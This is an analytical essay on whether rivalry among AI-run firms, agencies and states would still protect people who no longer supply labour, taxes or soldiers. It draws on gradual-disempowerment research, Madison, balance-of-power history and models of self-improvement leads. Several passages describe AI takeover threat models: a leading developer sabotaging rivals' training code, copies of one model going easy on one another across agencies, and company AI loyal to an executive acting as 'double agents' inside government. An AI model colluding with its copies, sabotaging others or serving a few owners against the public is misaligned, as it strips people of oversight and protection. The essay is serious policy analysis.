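# Checks and balances among AI-run institutions that no longer represent humans

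## How institutions could stop needing people

Checks and balances divide power among several bodies, giving each the means and the motive to stop the others from overreaching. The branches of a constitutional government are the standard example. Rival firms and rival states restrain one another more loosely, through competition and the threat of war. Ordinary people have benefited from such rivalries in large part because the rivals needed them. Parties needed votes, firms needed workers and customers, and armies needed recruits. Artificial intelligence (AI) could end that need. If AI systems did most of the work and made most of the decisions in firms, agencies and armies, these bodies might still restrain one another, but it is unclear why they would do so on behalf of people who no longer supplied them with anything.

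Much writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns deliberate misuse or a sudden seizure of control by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which no AI system has to plot against anyone. Machines become the cheaper or better choice for one task after another. Those who keep relying on human workers and judgment lose ground to those who don't, and people end up with little influence over the institutions they live under.

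### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees it. They attribute this to two mechanisms. People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also steer them implicitly, because institutions depend on human labour and thought and damage themselves if they serve people too badly. A dictator who has abolished elections still needs clerks, police and farmers, and has to keep them fed and more or less willing. Similarly, a creed that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, but it could outlast the harm it does to people if AI systems wrote, spread and consumed it.

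Kulveit and colleagues suspect that for states the implicit mechanism, the need for people, matters more than elections do. They think people overlook it because no society has ever run without human labour. The claim is hard to test for the same reason, and states that live on oil revenue are only a rough substitute for such a society. Still, the explicit controls clearly depend on the implicit one. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts a seller who needs those particular customers. People also cannot count on the economy, the state and culture to correct one another, because the influence of one on another can work against human interests as easily as for them.

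*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever human minds can), reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of production. When machines replace labour, human effort matters less relative to factories and data centres, so society has less incentive to care about people. Those who already hold power also become more effective and harder to remove.

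### What people supply to a firm, a state and an army

A stake here means something people supply or can withhold that gives an institution a reason to heed them. Most stakes are labour, taxes, votes, purchases, ownership or force. AI does not remove these stakes all at once or in the same way.

A firm depends on people for labour, purchases and capital. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to the tasks that remained. AI that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves far fewer tasks to move to. Competition pushes firms to replace people, because a firm that waits for a person to approve each investment is slower than a rival that does not. It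 also bears the cost of minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, which do not apply to software. As wages fall, so do purchases, since most people buy with what they earn. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households become minor customers. The main objection to this argument rests on ownership, because a firm can replace every employee and still have the same shareholders.

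A state relies on taxes, the work of officials, everyday compliance with the law and, in democracies, votes. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of more inclusive government to rulers' dependence on their subjects for revenue, labour and military service. A state gains much less from having healthy, educated and employed citizens if its revenue comes from the profits of AI firms instead of income tax. Officials can also delay an order, read a rule leniently or refuse to comply. AI systems that stay under control build no power base of their own and raise no objections of conscience, which some governments will see as an advantage.

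Automation does not change citizens' right to vote, but it can leave a government needing neither their money nor their cooperation. Such a government risks less if it ignores or curtails that right or rolls back other liberties. Legislators who rely on AI systems to draft bills and even explain existing law may also decide less than they appear to.

An army needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government that turns its troops on the population they come from risks a mutiny, a coup or a general revolt. Autonomous weapons remove this check, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest movement before it grows. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the pressure to adopt such systems to arms races, where a country that forgoes a superior system looks irresponsible to its own security planners. The paper leaves open whether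 AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could permit anything like human disobedience. This matters because property titles and election results bind the powerful only while somebody with weapons is willing to enforce them.

### A tax agency that lives on AI firms

Imagine a national tax agency that collects most of its revenue from a handful of AI firms. AI systems choose which returns to audit, assess what each firm owes, draft the rules and answer letters from the public. A human commissioner signs the annual report, and the agency officially belongs to the public. It is still an AI-run institution, meaning a firm, agency, army or other body in which AI systems make most of the decisions and do most of the work, whoever formally owns it.

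A tax agency today depends on wage earners. They supply much of its money, most of them file honestly without being forced to, and some of them work there. The imagined AI-run agency would hardly need them. It would lose more revenue if one AI firm moved its data centres abroad than if every citizen stopped filing, so it would probably act on the firm's complaints before citizens' complaints.

The agency could serve people well without representing them. It might answer a pensioner's letter within seconds and still write its rules to suit the firms that fund it. People are represented, in the sense that matters for checks and balances, when their interests count in the decisions of at least one of the competing powers. A legislature that the pensioner can help vote out could represent her, provided it can still overrule the agency.

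Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay well off, or even grow richer, while their share of influence over the economy and the state shrinks. Such a society might have fast growth, little crime, less petty corruption and efficient public services, while a growing share of its output goes to computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, though entertainment might stay cheap. This could happen if AI firms outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, or if producers drop goods that only people want and the supply chains for those goods decay.

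Relative disempowerment need not become absolute, but a comfortable population without stakes has little to fall back on if the institutions that keep it comfortable change their policies. Delegation alone does not put people in that position. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A legislature that hands tax assessment to AI systems, for example, can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. People could still hold formal authority in such cases.

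### The objection from ownership and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a partly sympathetic critic, accepts that people would stop earning wages but argues that humanity would not lose control as a result, because some people would still own the firms. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition should push those wages down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, because anyone can copy an AI worker. That leaves the AI systems little to save, and governments can tax whatever remains. Owners can have AI systems invest for them, so they need not fall behind for lack of skill.

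The critic is equally doubtful about the state. A few dozen people lead the main governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned (that is, do not pursue ends their users would reject), these leaders would have truthful advisers to warn them and would be few enough to strike a deal. The critic guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar objection about democracies, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

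*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares humanity to the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled the political system, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players. New wealth came from factories and railways, which they mostly did not own, and no investor can buy a share of every new venture. Growth also dilutes the share held by existing owners. If a fraction *e* of the incumbents' share of capital passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the incumbents hold (1 − *e*)^*n* of the total after *n* rounds. When *e* is 1%, they lose half their share after about 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents in real economies probably capture less than half of new value, and when *e* is 50%, their share falls below 1% after seven rounds.

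The arithmetic is correct, but the aristocrats lost out to other people. For humanity as a whole to be diluted in the same way, the newcomers would have to be AI systems that own property themselves, and the critic sees no competitive pressure on owners to allow that. Beren also finds little direct economic incentive to build such systems, but his last argument applies even without them. Shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and the gap would widen if the managers were AI systems working faster than any person could follow. Owners could then lose their say in how the company is run while still holding legal title and receiving dividends.

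Kulveit made much the same point about the state in reply to the critic in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, using the example of HM Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax agency. It descends from bodies that have collected customs for the Crown since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds. The present king has neither power, though the agency still bears his title. Kulveit expects AI systems in an institution to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. If they served one person, such as a president, he argues, the republic would have become a personal dictatorship, which both the state apparatus and the citizens would resist.

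The critic asked why officeholders would not notice and adjust the systems' goals, and why an AI system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors responded to the first question by suggesting that leaders might see what was coming and accept it, taking a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI systems inherit the domain, and that each such bargain would push rivals to make the same one. Kulveit's side has no full answer to the second question. Another commenter objected to the royal analogy. English kings lost their powers through civil war, an execution and a deposition, which looks more like a violent takeover than a slow drift. The objection is fair. The analogy illustrates where formal authority can end up, but does little to explain how it gets there.

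Another weakness of ownership is that it depends on the state. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that a property right is often a row in a database, and that enforcing it ultimately depends on the state's monopoly of violence and its will to act. People who live on dividends or public transfers are more exposed to a change in that will than people who live on wages, because they may starve if the payments stop, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn. Taxing AI income to support everyone has the same drawback, and the chance to introduce such a tax may not last. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, urges legislatures to act before they lose the incentive to do so.

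Many people would start with almost no assets. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with little saved when AI takes their jobs could not support themselves afterwards.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of this argument, accepts most of it. The paper grants that states would lose their incentive to put citizens' interests first once citizens' labour had no economic value, and that power could gather in a small group of owners, executives and officials. The disagreement is over whether that group would also lose power. Even if it didn't, checks and balances would not protect the public, because competing institutions that answer only to a few dozen people would represent only those people. Everyone else would be like a pensioner, dependent on institutions that don't need their work.

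### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

All of this assumes that AI can replace nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled early enough, people would keep many of their stakes.

The real counterpart of the imagined agency, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), suggests that institutions still need people. In October 2026, its head was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). But it still relies on its staff. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year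 (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). In 2026, it hired more than 4,000 people.

One agency's experience is weak evidence about a whole government, and a sudden loss of experienced staff is a poor test of what AI could do in their place. But an AI-run institution would not have had to rehire on that scale. Most governments also still rely heavily on their citizens for revenue, and in democracies those citizens still elect the legislatures that write the tax code.

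## What makes one power check another

One power checks another when it has both the ability and the motive to stop it from doing a particular thing. A court may be able to stop a government from jailing a newspaper editor but not from starting a war. Imposing serious consequences for an act can work as well as blocking it. A check can also work for years without anyone using it, as when a government leaves the editor alone because it expects to lose in court.

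A simple inequality captures the motive. Suppose power A is deciding whether to stop power B from doing something that would cost A an amount *L* and cost the public an amount *H*. Intervening costs A an amount *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A gains by intervening when

*p*(*L* + *wH*) > *c*

where *w* is the weight A gives to losses that fall on the public. An elected government has a *w* above zero, if only because voters can remove it. An institution that needs nothing from people and has no concern for them has a *w* of zero, and then the size of the public's loss makes no difference. Say that *L* is 5, *H* is 1,000, *c* is 10 and *p* is one half. With a *w* of zero, A expects to save 2.5 by spending 10, so it stays out. With a *w* of only 0.02 it expects to save 12.5, and it intervenes.

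### Madison's mechanism

James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a February 1788 newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution, is the best-known account of how to give each power both the ability and the motive to check the others. Madison thought that written limits on each branch of government would not hold by themselves, and that the branches had to keep one another within them.

To check the others, each branch needs a will of its own. Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their salaries, since a judge whose pay the legislature controls is independent in name only. Each branch also needs means of defence in proportion to the danger it faces. The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so Madison would divide it into two chambers and elect them in different ways. The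 executive is weaker and needs added powers, such as a veto. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be enough, because a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Officials check one another out of self-interest. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that an official's interest must be tied to the rights of the office. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's powers becomes less important, so she resists whether or not she cares about liberty.

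When an ambitious senator guards the Senate's powers, she protects the Senate. She also protects the public, but only because citizens gave the Senate those powers and can vote to give them to someone else. In Madison's design, all authority comes from society and continues to depend on it. He called that dependence the primary control on government, and rivalry between offices an auxiliary precaution.

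Madison wrote that one way to shield a minority from a hostile majority is to set up an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this was unreliable protection, because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn against both groups. An AI-run institution that needs nothing from people would be independent of society in the same way. Madison preferred a large republic with so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite except on fair terms. That helps any group whose support others may one day want, but it did little for the enslaved people of 1788, who had no votes to offer a coalition.

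### When the motive leaves the institution

The tie between officials and their offices proved weaker than Madison expected. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that party politics can outweigh that tie. They think it is a fantasy to expect Congress to restrain the president out of institutional self-interest when one party controls both. According to *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, NYU Law's account of the article, a single party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

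As Varol (2017), another law professor, explains, the reason is that officials' ambitions now depend largely on how well their whole party does, so members of the same party in different branches have strong motives to support one another. He reports that under unified government, presidential vetoes virtually disappear and Congress delegates more power to the executive. The missing vetoes are weak evidence, since a president has less to object to in bills from his own party. The delegation is stronger evidence, because legislators are giving away the powers that Madison expected them to guard.

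Courts do not reliably make up for a Congress that fails to check the president. Levinson and Pildes point out that judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or silently gone along with it. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's September 2001 authorisation of military force was enough to justify military detentions. Judicial review may therefore be strong only under divided government, when people need it least. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* considers a partial exception, the court rulings against some of the Trump administration's plans, including its travel ban. But most of the resistance came from liberal judges, and the conservative Supreme Court let the ban stand.

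The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised Levinson and Pildes's article but told NYU Law that it might overstate its case in places. He cited Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to defend Congress's powers against a Republican administration. Specter had no notable success, so his example is better evidence that some people remain loyal to their institution than that such loyalty is effective. Levinson and Pildes propose, among other remedies, giving the minority party its own oversight tools during unified government, since that party has a motive to check the president.

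AI could restore the tie between an institution and those who run it, which parties broke. If the AI systems in an agency serve the agency, as Kulveit expects, they have no party careers to protect and might defend its budget and jurisdiction more steadily than politicians do. The agency would then be a better check on its rivals, though it might still no longer represent the public. But if several agencies use the same AI model, its copies might act like members of a party and go easy on one another. The agencies might then not check one another at all.

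### Domination, harm to rivals and harm to outsiders

People may want checks and balances to stop any single power from dominating, to protect the competing powers from harm, or to protect outsiders, whose interests none of the powers takes into account. It is easy to mistake success at one of these goals for success at another.

In a hypothetical case, three AI-run firms share a river with a town whose residents they neither employ nor trade with. One firm tries to seize the only dam, and the other two resist because whoever holds the dam could shut them down. The firm then diverts water from a competitor's cooling plant, and the competitor fights back. Finally, it diverts the town's drinking water. The other two firms could still intervene, but they have no reason to because they lose nothing.

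A firm's rivals might still intervene if taking the town's water would make it strong enough to threaten them. The town would then benefit from their fear of domination. But the rivals could also keep up by taking some of the town's water themselves, which would restore the balance just as well but leave the town worse off than if only one firm had taken water.

Constitutional writing often treats preventing domination as the main goal. The National Constitution Center's *The Separation of Powers* quotes Madison's definition of tyranny as the accumulation of all powers in the same hands, even elected ones. It infers that, for Madison, Americans' freedom depends less on how they choose their leaders than on whether different people hold the different powers. This is a sound warning against relying on elections alone, but it doesn't show that dividing power would be enough without elections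 or something else that makes officials need the public. For example, the three firms divide power over the river quite evenly, but the town can still run short of water.

### The hope as its advocates state it

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Ramez Naam argues for many AI systems in many hands. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are much safer than one laboratory, and that open models, which anyone can download and run, further reduce the danger of monopoly. Wide access also gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He wants the whole community to use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs".

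In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam contrasts this "plural" world with a "singleton", a single superintelligent system designed to be safe. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof falls on those who want a singleton. A reader objected that diversity is not good in itself, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example.

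Naam's history is a good argument against a singleton, but it is less helpful on whether plurality would protect people whom no institution needs. The plural societies he admires also relied on their citizens as workers, soldiers and voters, so their record doesn't show how much citizens benefited from rivalry and how much from being needed. His own plural world keeps people in a strong position, since much of its safety comes from billions of them commanding powerful AI. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk, but people could lose their stakes even in a world where no single model is dangerous.

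The science fiction writer David Brin's proposal relies more on the AI systems themselves. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he suggests handling most foreseeable problems through "reciprocal accountability", in which diverse minds compete fairly and expose one another's errors and abuses. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, which traces the idea to a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes the most appealing version of the result, in which ordinary humans look up at a great variety of "mega minds" that argue vigorously but politely under civil rules and keep one another honest.

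Brin (2023) takes his models from markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, which he considers the only arrangements that have ever worked. He argues that the most capable AI systems can be rivals only if they have incentives to become separate individuals. He also agrees with a correspondent that competitive games need rules and referees, and he sees politics as the way people settle on those rules.

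The conditions are sensible, but they bring human influence back in. Referees in Brin's models answer to someone, such as a league, an electorate or a profession. If people can no longer make AI-run institutions obey the rules, the institutions will choose their own referees, who may penalise harm to other institutions and ignore harm to people. An essay from Imagining the Digital Future (2026) mentions rivalry between lawyers as one way synthetic beings might hold one another accountable. Opposing lawyers do expose each other's weak arguments, but each does so for a client, and even a hard-fought trial can badly hurt someone who has no lawyer there.

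IEET's *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights* comes closest to explaining why the AI systems would go on protecting people. Citizens who don't understand a subject already watch experts argue about it, and they are reassured when the experts hold one another to account. The essay predicts that future AI leaders may despair at having to answer to humans, but that wise ones will keep the arrangement because they know they might be wrong and value criticism. This gives them a reason to keep critics, but those critics need to be human only if people notice mistakes that other AI systems would miss.

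### The hope as an argument

Naam and Brin both expect people to keep some of their influence. To find out what rivalry could do without it, the argument has to leave that influence out. It then needs four premises:

1. Several AI powers of comparable strength persist.
2. Some of them gain by stopping others from harming people.
3. They reach no agreement that leaves people out.
4. What people need to live falls within what some rival defends.

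Therefore, people are protected.

The town on the river depends on all four premises. If one firm absorbs the others, nobody is left to stop it. If the firms remain separate but none gains by defending the town, they will let the town lose its water. A firm that would gain by defending it could still accept a share of the water in return for staying quiet. And firms that reliably defend the river because they need it too may do nothing about smoke that harms only people's lungs.

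Under this conclusion, people are safe but have no say in how the powers run things. The premises don't require any power to care about people, though the second premise would be much easier to satisfy if a power valued people for their own sake. Otherwise, people are protected incidentally, because a rule or a rivalry serves someone else. Incidental protection can be real. For example, a tenant stays warm when the landlord heats the building to keep the pipes from freezing. But if new pipes can withstand the cold, the tenant has no grounds to insist that the landlord keep the heat on.

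The second premise also requires more than that the rivals would prefer people to be safe. Suppose five firms would each lose 4 units if the town were lost, perhaps because the townspeople maintain a road, and any one firm could certainly prevent this by spending 10. Together they would lose 20, so protecting the town is worthwhile for the group. But a firm acting alone would spend 10 to save 4, and each would rather another firm paid. Adding more firms makes a conspiracy against the town harder to arrange, but it gives no single firm a better reason to act. The firms could solve this by sharing the cost, but firms that can negotiate that deal may also be able to negotiate one to divide the town's water.

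### The reply from gradual disempowerment

People commonly expect the economy, culture and the state to correct one another. Governments regulate markets, for instance, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this appeal to checks and balances and reply to it in three parts.

The economy, culture and government can influence one another whether or not the result serves human values. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway public policy and attitudes to smoking. Cultural movements have justified discrimination that governments then wrote into law, and governments have seized property and controlled information to make the seizure look legitimate. If one system stops serving people, it can therefore cause the others to stop as well, and AI systems may be better than people at finding opportunities to exert this kind of influence.

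This matters for the second premise because one power's ability to influence another does not determine which way it will push. But an institution that is indifferent to people is not necessarily hostile to them, and in the tobacco case many governments eventually made some correction by taxing cigarettes heavily and restricting advertising. They did so on behalf of people who voted and whose illnesses cost public health systems money. The examples suggest that checks between institutions fail people fairly often even when people have stakes in them, but they do not show how much worse the failures would be without those stakes.

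Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a system that still serves people restrains one that doesn't, the burden can shift onto the healthy system. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state replaces the lost wages by redistributing the profits. Citizens then lose the influence over the government that their taxes gave them, and the government gains power over them because they depend on it for their income.

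The same thing can happen with culture. To protect people from harmful AI-made media, a state needs the power to decide which expression is acceptable, and that power makes it harder for citizens to hold the state to account. Giving voters more control over the state would help, but it would also expose the state to whatever AI-driven culture leads voters to believe. These risks don't make redistribution or regulation a mistake, since people without wages still need an income. But a town that survives because one firm guards its water has to tolerate a lot from that firm. The four premises leave out the possibility that a defender can become a danger by succeeding.

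Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same incentives act on all the systems. AI companies oppose some regulation to protect future profits. States race one another in AI research for economic and strategic advantage. Some people try to reduce the stigma against close relationships with AI because they want such relationships. These pressures grow as AI becomes more useful. Those who gain influence in one system also have a growing incentive to use it to gain influence in another.

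Shared incentives matter because several powers seem safer than one largely in the hope that they won't all fail at once. Suppose that each of five powers has a 50% chance of keeping some reason to defend people. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If a single pressure, such as the cost of employing people, determines the outcome for all five, the probability is only 50%, and adding more powers does not raise it. Real institutions would fall somewhere in between. They differ in their laws, owners and histories, but competition tends to erode differences that cost money.

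The reply covers influence between different kinds of system, but the hope mostly concerns rivals of the same kind, such as two AI-run states or two AI-run firms. Two hostile states have a strong reason to obstruct each other, although neither has a standing reason to obstruct its own economy. Such rivals would probably keep checking each other long after they had stopped needing people. Whether people benefited would depend on how often an act that harmed them also made one of the rivals lose something it wanted to keep.

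## Whether several AI powers would remain

Anyone who hopes that rivalry among AI powers will protect people must first assume that several powers of comparable strength will remain. That assumption fails if one power gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it gets so far ahead that all the others together could not stop it. Whether any power does so depends on how far it leads its closest rival, how fast AI can improve AI during that lead, whether each improvement makes the next one harder, and whether attack is easier than defence.

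### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up their own development, and their capability then doubles every *T* months. A developer that is *m* months ahead of a rival on the same path is more capable by a factor of

2^(*m*/*T*)

With a lead of six months and a doubling time of twelve, the factor is about 1.4. If strength simply added up, two such rivals could outweigh the leader. With a doubling time of one month, the factor is 64, and the leader would outweigh 63 of them. A change from slow to fast doubling is therefore dangerous even in a close race. If the leader enters the fast phase first, its advantage grows from 1.4 to 64 in the six months before its rival gets there. (Being 64 times as capable by some research measure need not mean being 64 times as strong in a war or a market.)

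The doubling time may not stay fixed. A simple model of growth is

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^*a*

where *C* is capability, *k* is a constant and *a* measures the returns to self-improvement. When *a* is 1, the doubling time is constant. When *a* is above 1, it keeps shrinking and the leader pulls further away until something else, such as the supply of chips, slows it down. When *a* is below 1, returns diminish and the rival catches up. If *a* is one half, for example, capability grows roughly with the square of time. After a year, a leader would have 144 units against 36 for a rival six months behind, which is four times as much. After five years, it would have only 1.2 times as much.

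Early writing about an "intelligence explosion" often assumed doubling times of hours or less. At one doubling an hour, a one-day lead would be a nearly 17-million-fold advantage. Present methods are much slower. If training a successor takes three to six months, a six-month lead amounts to one or two generations of models. New chip factories and power stations take even longer to build.

Returns to computing power also appear to diminish. Each further reduction in a language model's prediction errors takes a multiple of the previous computing power, and steady progress has so far required rapidly growing budgets. This is only indirect evidence, because a small drop in prediction error can greatly increase what a model can do.

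### Turning a lead into control

A leader has to use its advantage before its rivals catch up. The quickest way is probably a cyberattack that deletes a rival's models, or quietly makes the next one worse by planting small errors in the training code. Buying up the world's chips or hiring away every competitor's staff would probably take longer than a lead of a few months, and political influence takes election cycles to build. Whether several AI powers remain therefore depends heavily on computer security around the time of the fast phase. Rivals with slightly weaker AI could use it to find and repair many of the flaws the leader would exploit, but nobody knows how well that would work against a much stronger attacker.

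Easy attacks can also help a state that is behind, because it would not need to match the leader's AI if it could wreck the data centres that run it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would respond to a state's attempt to gain sole control of the most powerful AI by sabotaging the project, through covert cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They argue that AI superpowers are already in this position because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

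The threat of attack could keep several states in contention, but only if rivals notice an attempt to pull ahead in time and would rather risk a war than lose. They would have little time to decide if a project became 64 times as capable in six months, and its owner could use the new AI to guard its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs upkeep, including clear warnings about what would trigger an attack and some transparency about data centres. It also applies mainly to states, since companies cannot lawfully bomb their competitors.

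### The case for many powers and the case for one

One AI power might come to dominate gradually. More chips bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, so a small early advantage could compound until rivals no longer mattered. The main counterargument is that rivals would notice the leader pulling ahead and ally against it. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually goes on to win, but human opponents tend to ally against the strongest player, and long games often settle into two evenly matched blocs. AI powers should be at least as good as human players at spotting a runaway leader. If returns diminish and the race is close, the likely result is a lasting oligopoly in which the leader could beat any one rival but not several at once.

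The games make this argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Their players care about little except winning, and they can negotiate instantly without using up any resources. Alliances also work only against modest leads, since two or three rivals can together offset a 1.4-fold lead but not a 64-fold one. And AI could remove an old limit on size. Large empires and companies suffer because governors, officials and managers pursue their own interests. Copies of a single AI system might cooperate much better, which would let the leader keep growing past the point where human organisations become unwieldy.

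The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that one developer could pull far ahead of its rivals. As AI makes it easier to find software flaws, commit fraud and fly armed drones, governments will need AI to protect themselves from AI. If one company's systems become vastly better than all others, the police and the army will have to rely on that company for protection, even against the company itself. If its AI were loyal to the chief executive instead of the lawful chain of command, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

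Whether several AI powers would remain depends on the speed of AI progress. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with a few months' lead around the time AI matches human researchers would quickly build something far more powerful than any competitor has. Someone who expects an oligopoly can accept her reasoning and still reject her forecast, because they disagree mostly about *T* and *a*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave open whether there would be one superhuman AI or several, and expect that either would kill everyone if built with present methods.

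Cotra is wary of trying to keep several companies equally capable, because it would be hard to do and a tighter race leaves developers less time for safety work. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Both rules would need outside verification. The first would narrow the gap between the leader and everyone else. But customers who use the leader's model still depend on the leader, so wider sales alone would not create another independent power.

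One commenter on the essay thought governments were more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies. The relevant powers would then be states, and three competing companies in one country might count as a single power.

### How close the leaders are

According to Cotra, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in AI capability for the last couple of years. This makes several powers more likely than one for now, though comparisons of released models can miss a lead held by a company's unreleased models.

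AI already helps with AI research, and even a moderate speed-up would make a lead worth more. In the example above, halving the doubling time from twelve months to six would raise the value of a six-month lead from 1.4 to 2, which is still far below 64.

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people tend to misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR also said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Leads could therefore start to widen while humans still do some of the research.

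The possible speed-up depends on the work that AI does not yet do. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, treats work other than coding as a possible bottleneck. If such work takes up half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, even instant coding would at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his model. The limit would also rise as AI took over more of the remaining work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, so a modest speed-up now is weak evidence of how large a later one would be.

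### Balances of power in history

States have the longest record of rivals trying to stop the strongest among them. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate, the others arm themselves or form alliances and stop it. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth point out that scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe and then tested it mostly there.

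In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) count eight historical cases as counterexamples to the claim that a bid for dominance always produces a balance of power. The case studies, in a companion book, cover the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

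In these studies, a state can dominate others without conquering them. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. Under the Ming dynasty, Korea and Vietnam had their own rulers but deferred to China. Several AI-run institutions could likewise survive in name while one of them made every important decision. The premise that several AI powers would remain would then be false.

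Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why rival states fail to stop a leading one. Each would rather leave the resistance to others. They may disagree about who the main threat is, or accept a share of the spoils. Powerful groups at home can also block the reforms a state needs to keep up. AI powers might have less trouble with reform, since replacing a model is easier than reforming an aristocracy, but they would still have an incentive to leave resistance to others.

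Wohlforth and colleagues found that a rising state was likely to become dominant when it could govern conquered territory well enough to add to its own strength, and when no new powers entered from outside. AI could make the first condition much easier to meet. A conqueror who captures a working data centre can install its own models there without having to win over a hostile population. Whether new powers could enter would depend on access to chips and good open models. If a few suppliers controlled the chips, the system would be closed to new powers, much as it was when past empires became dominant.

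Eight counterexamples are enough to refute a universal law, but not to estimate how likely a particular balance is to last. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four books, also concludes that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. Balances can still last a long time. China's rival states competed for about five centuries before Qin conquered the last of them in 221 BCE. An essay from Oxford University Press (2019) uses China to argue that dominance can be very stable. China later broke up into competing states more than once, however, so the essay's claim that its multistate system never reappeared is too strong. Five centuries of protection would be worth a great deal to people, but AI powers might go through a comparable struggle in much less time.

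Even in Europe, whether great powers balanced against a leading state depended on its strength and on whether it was a land or sea power. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent. They did not do so against weaker leading land powers, or against sea powers that were comparably dominant in the wider world. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe but much less so in the global maritime system. As sea power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets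 and are less interested in taking other great powers' territory.

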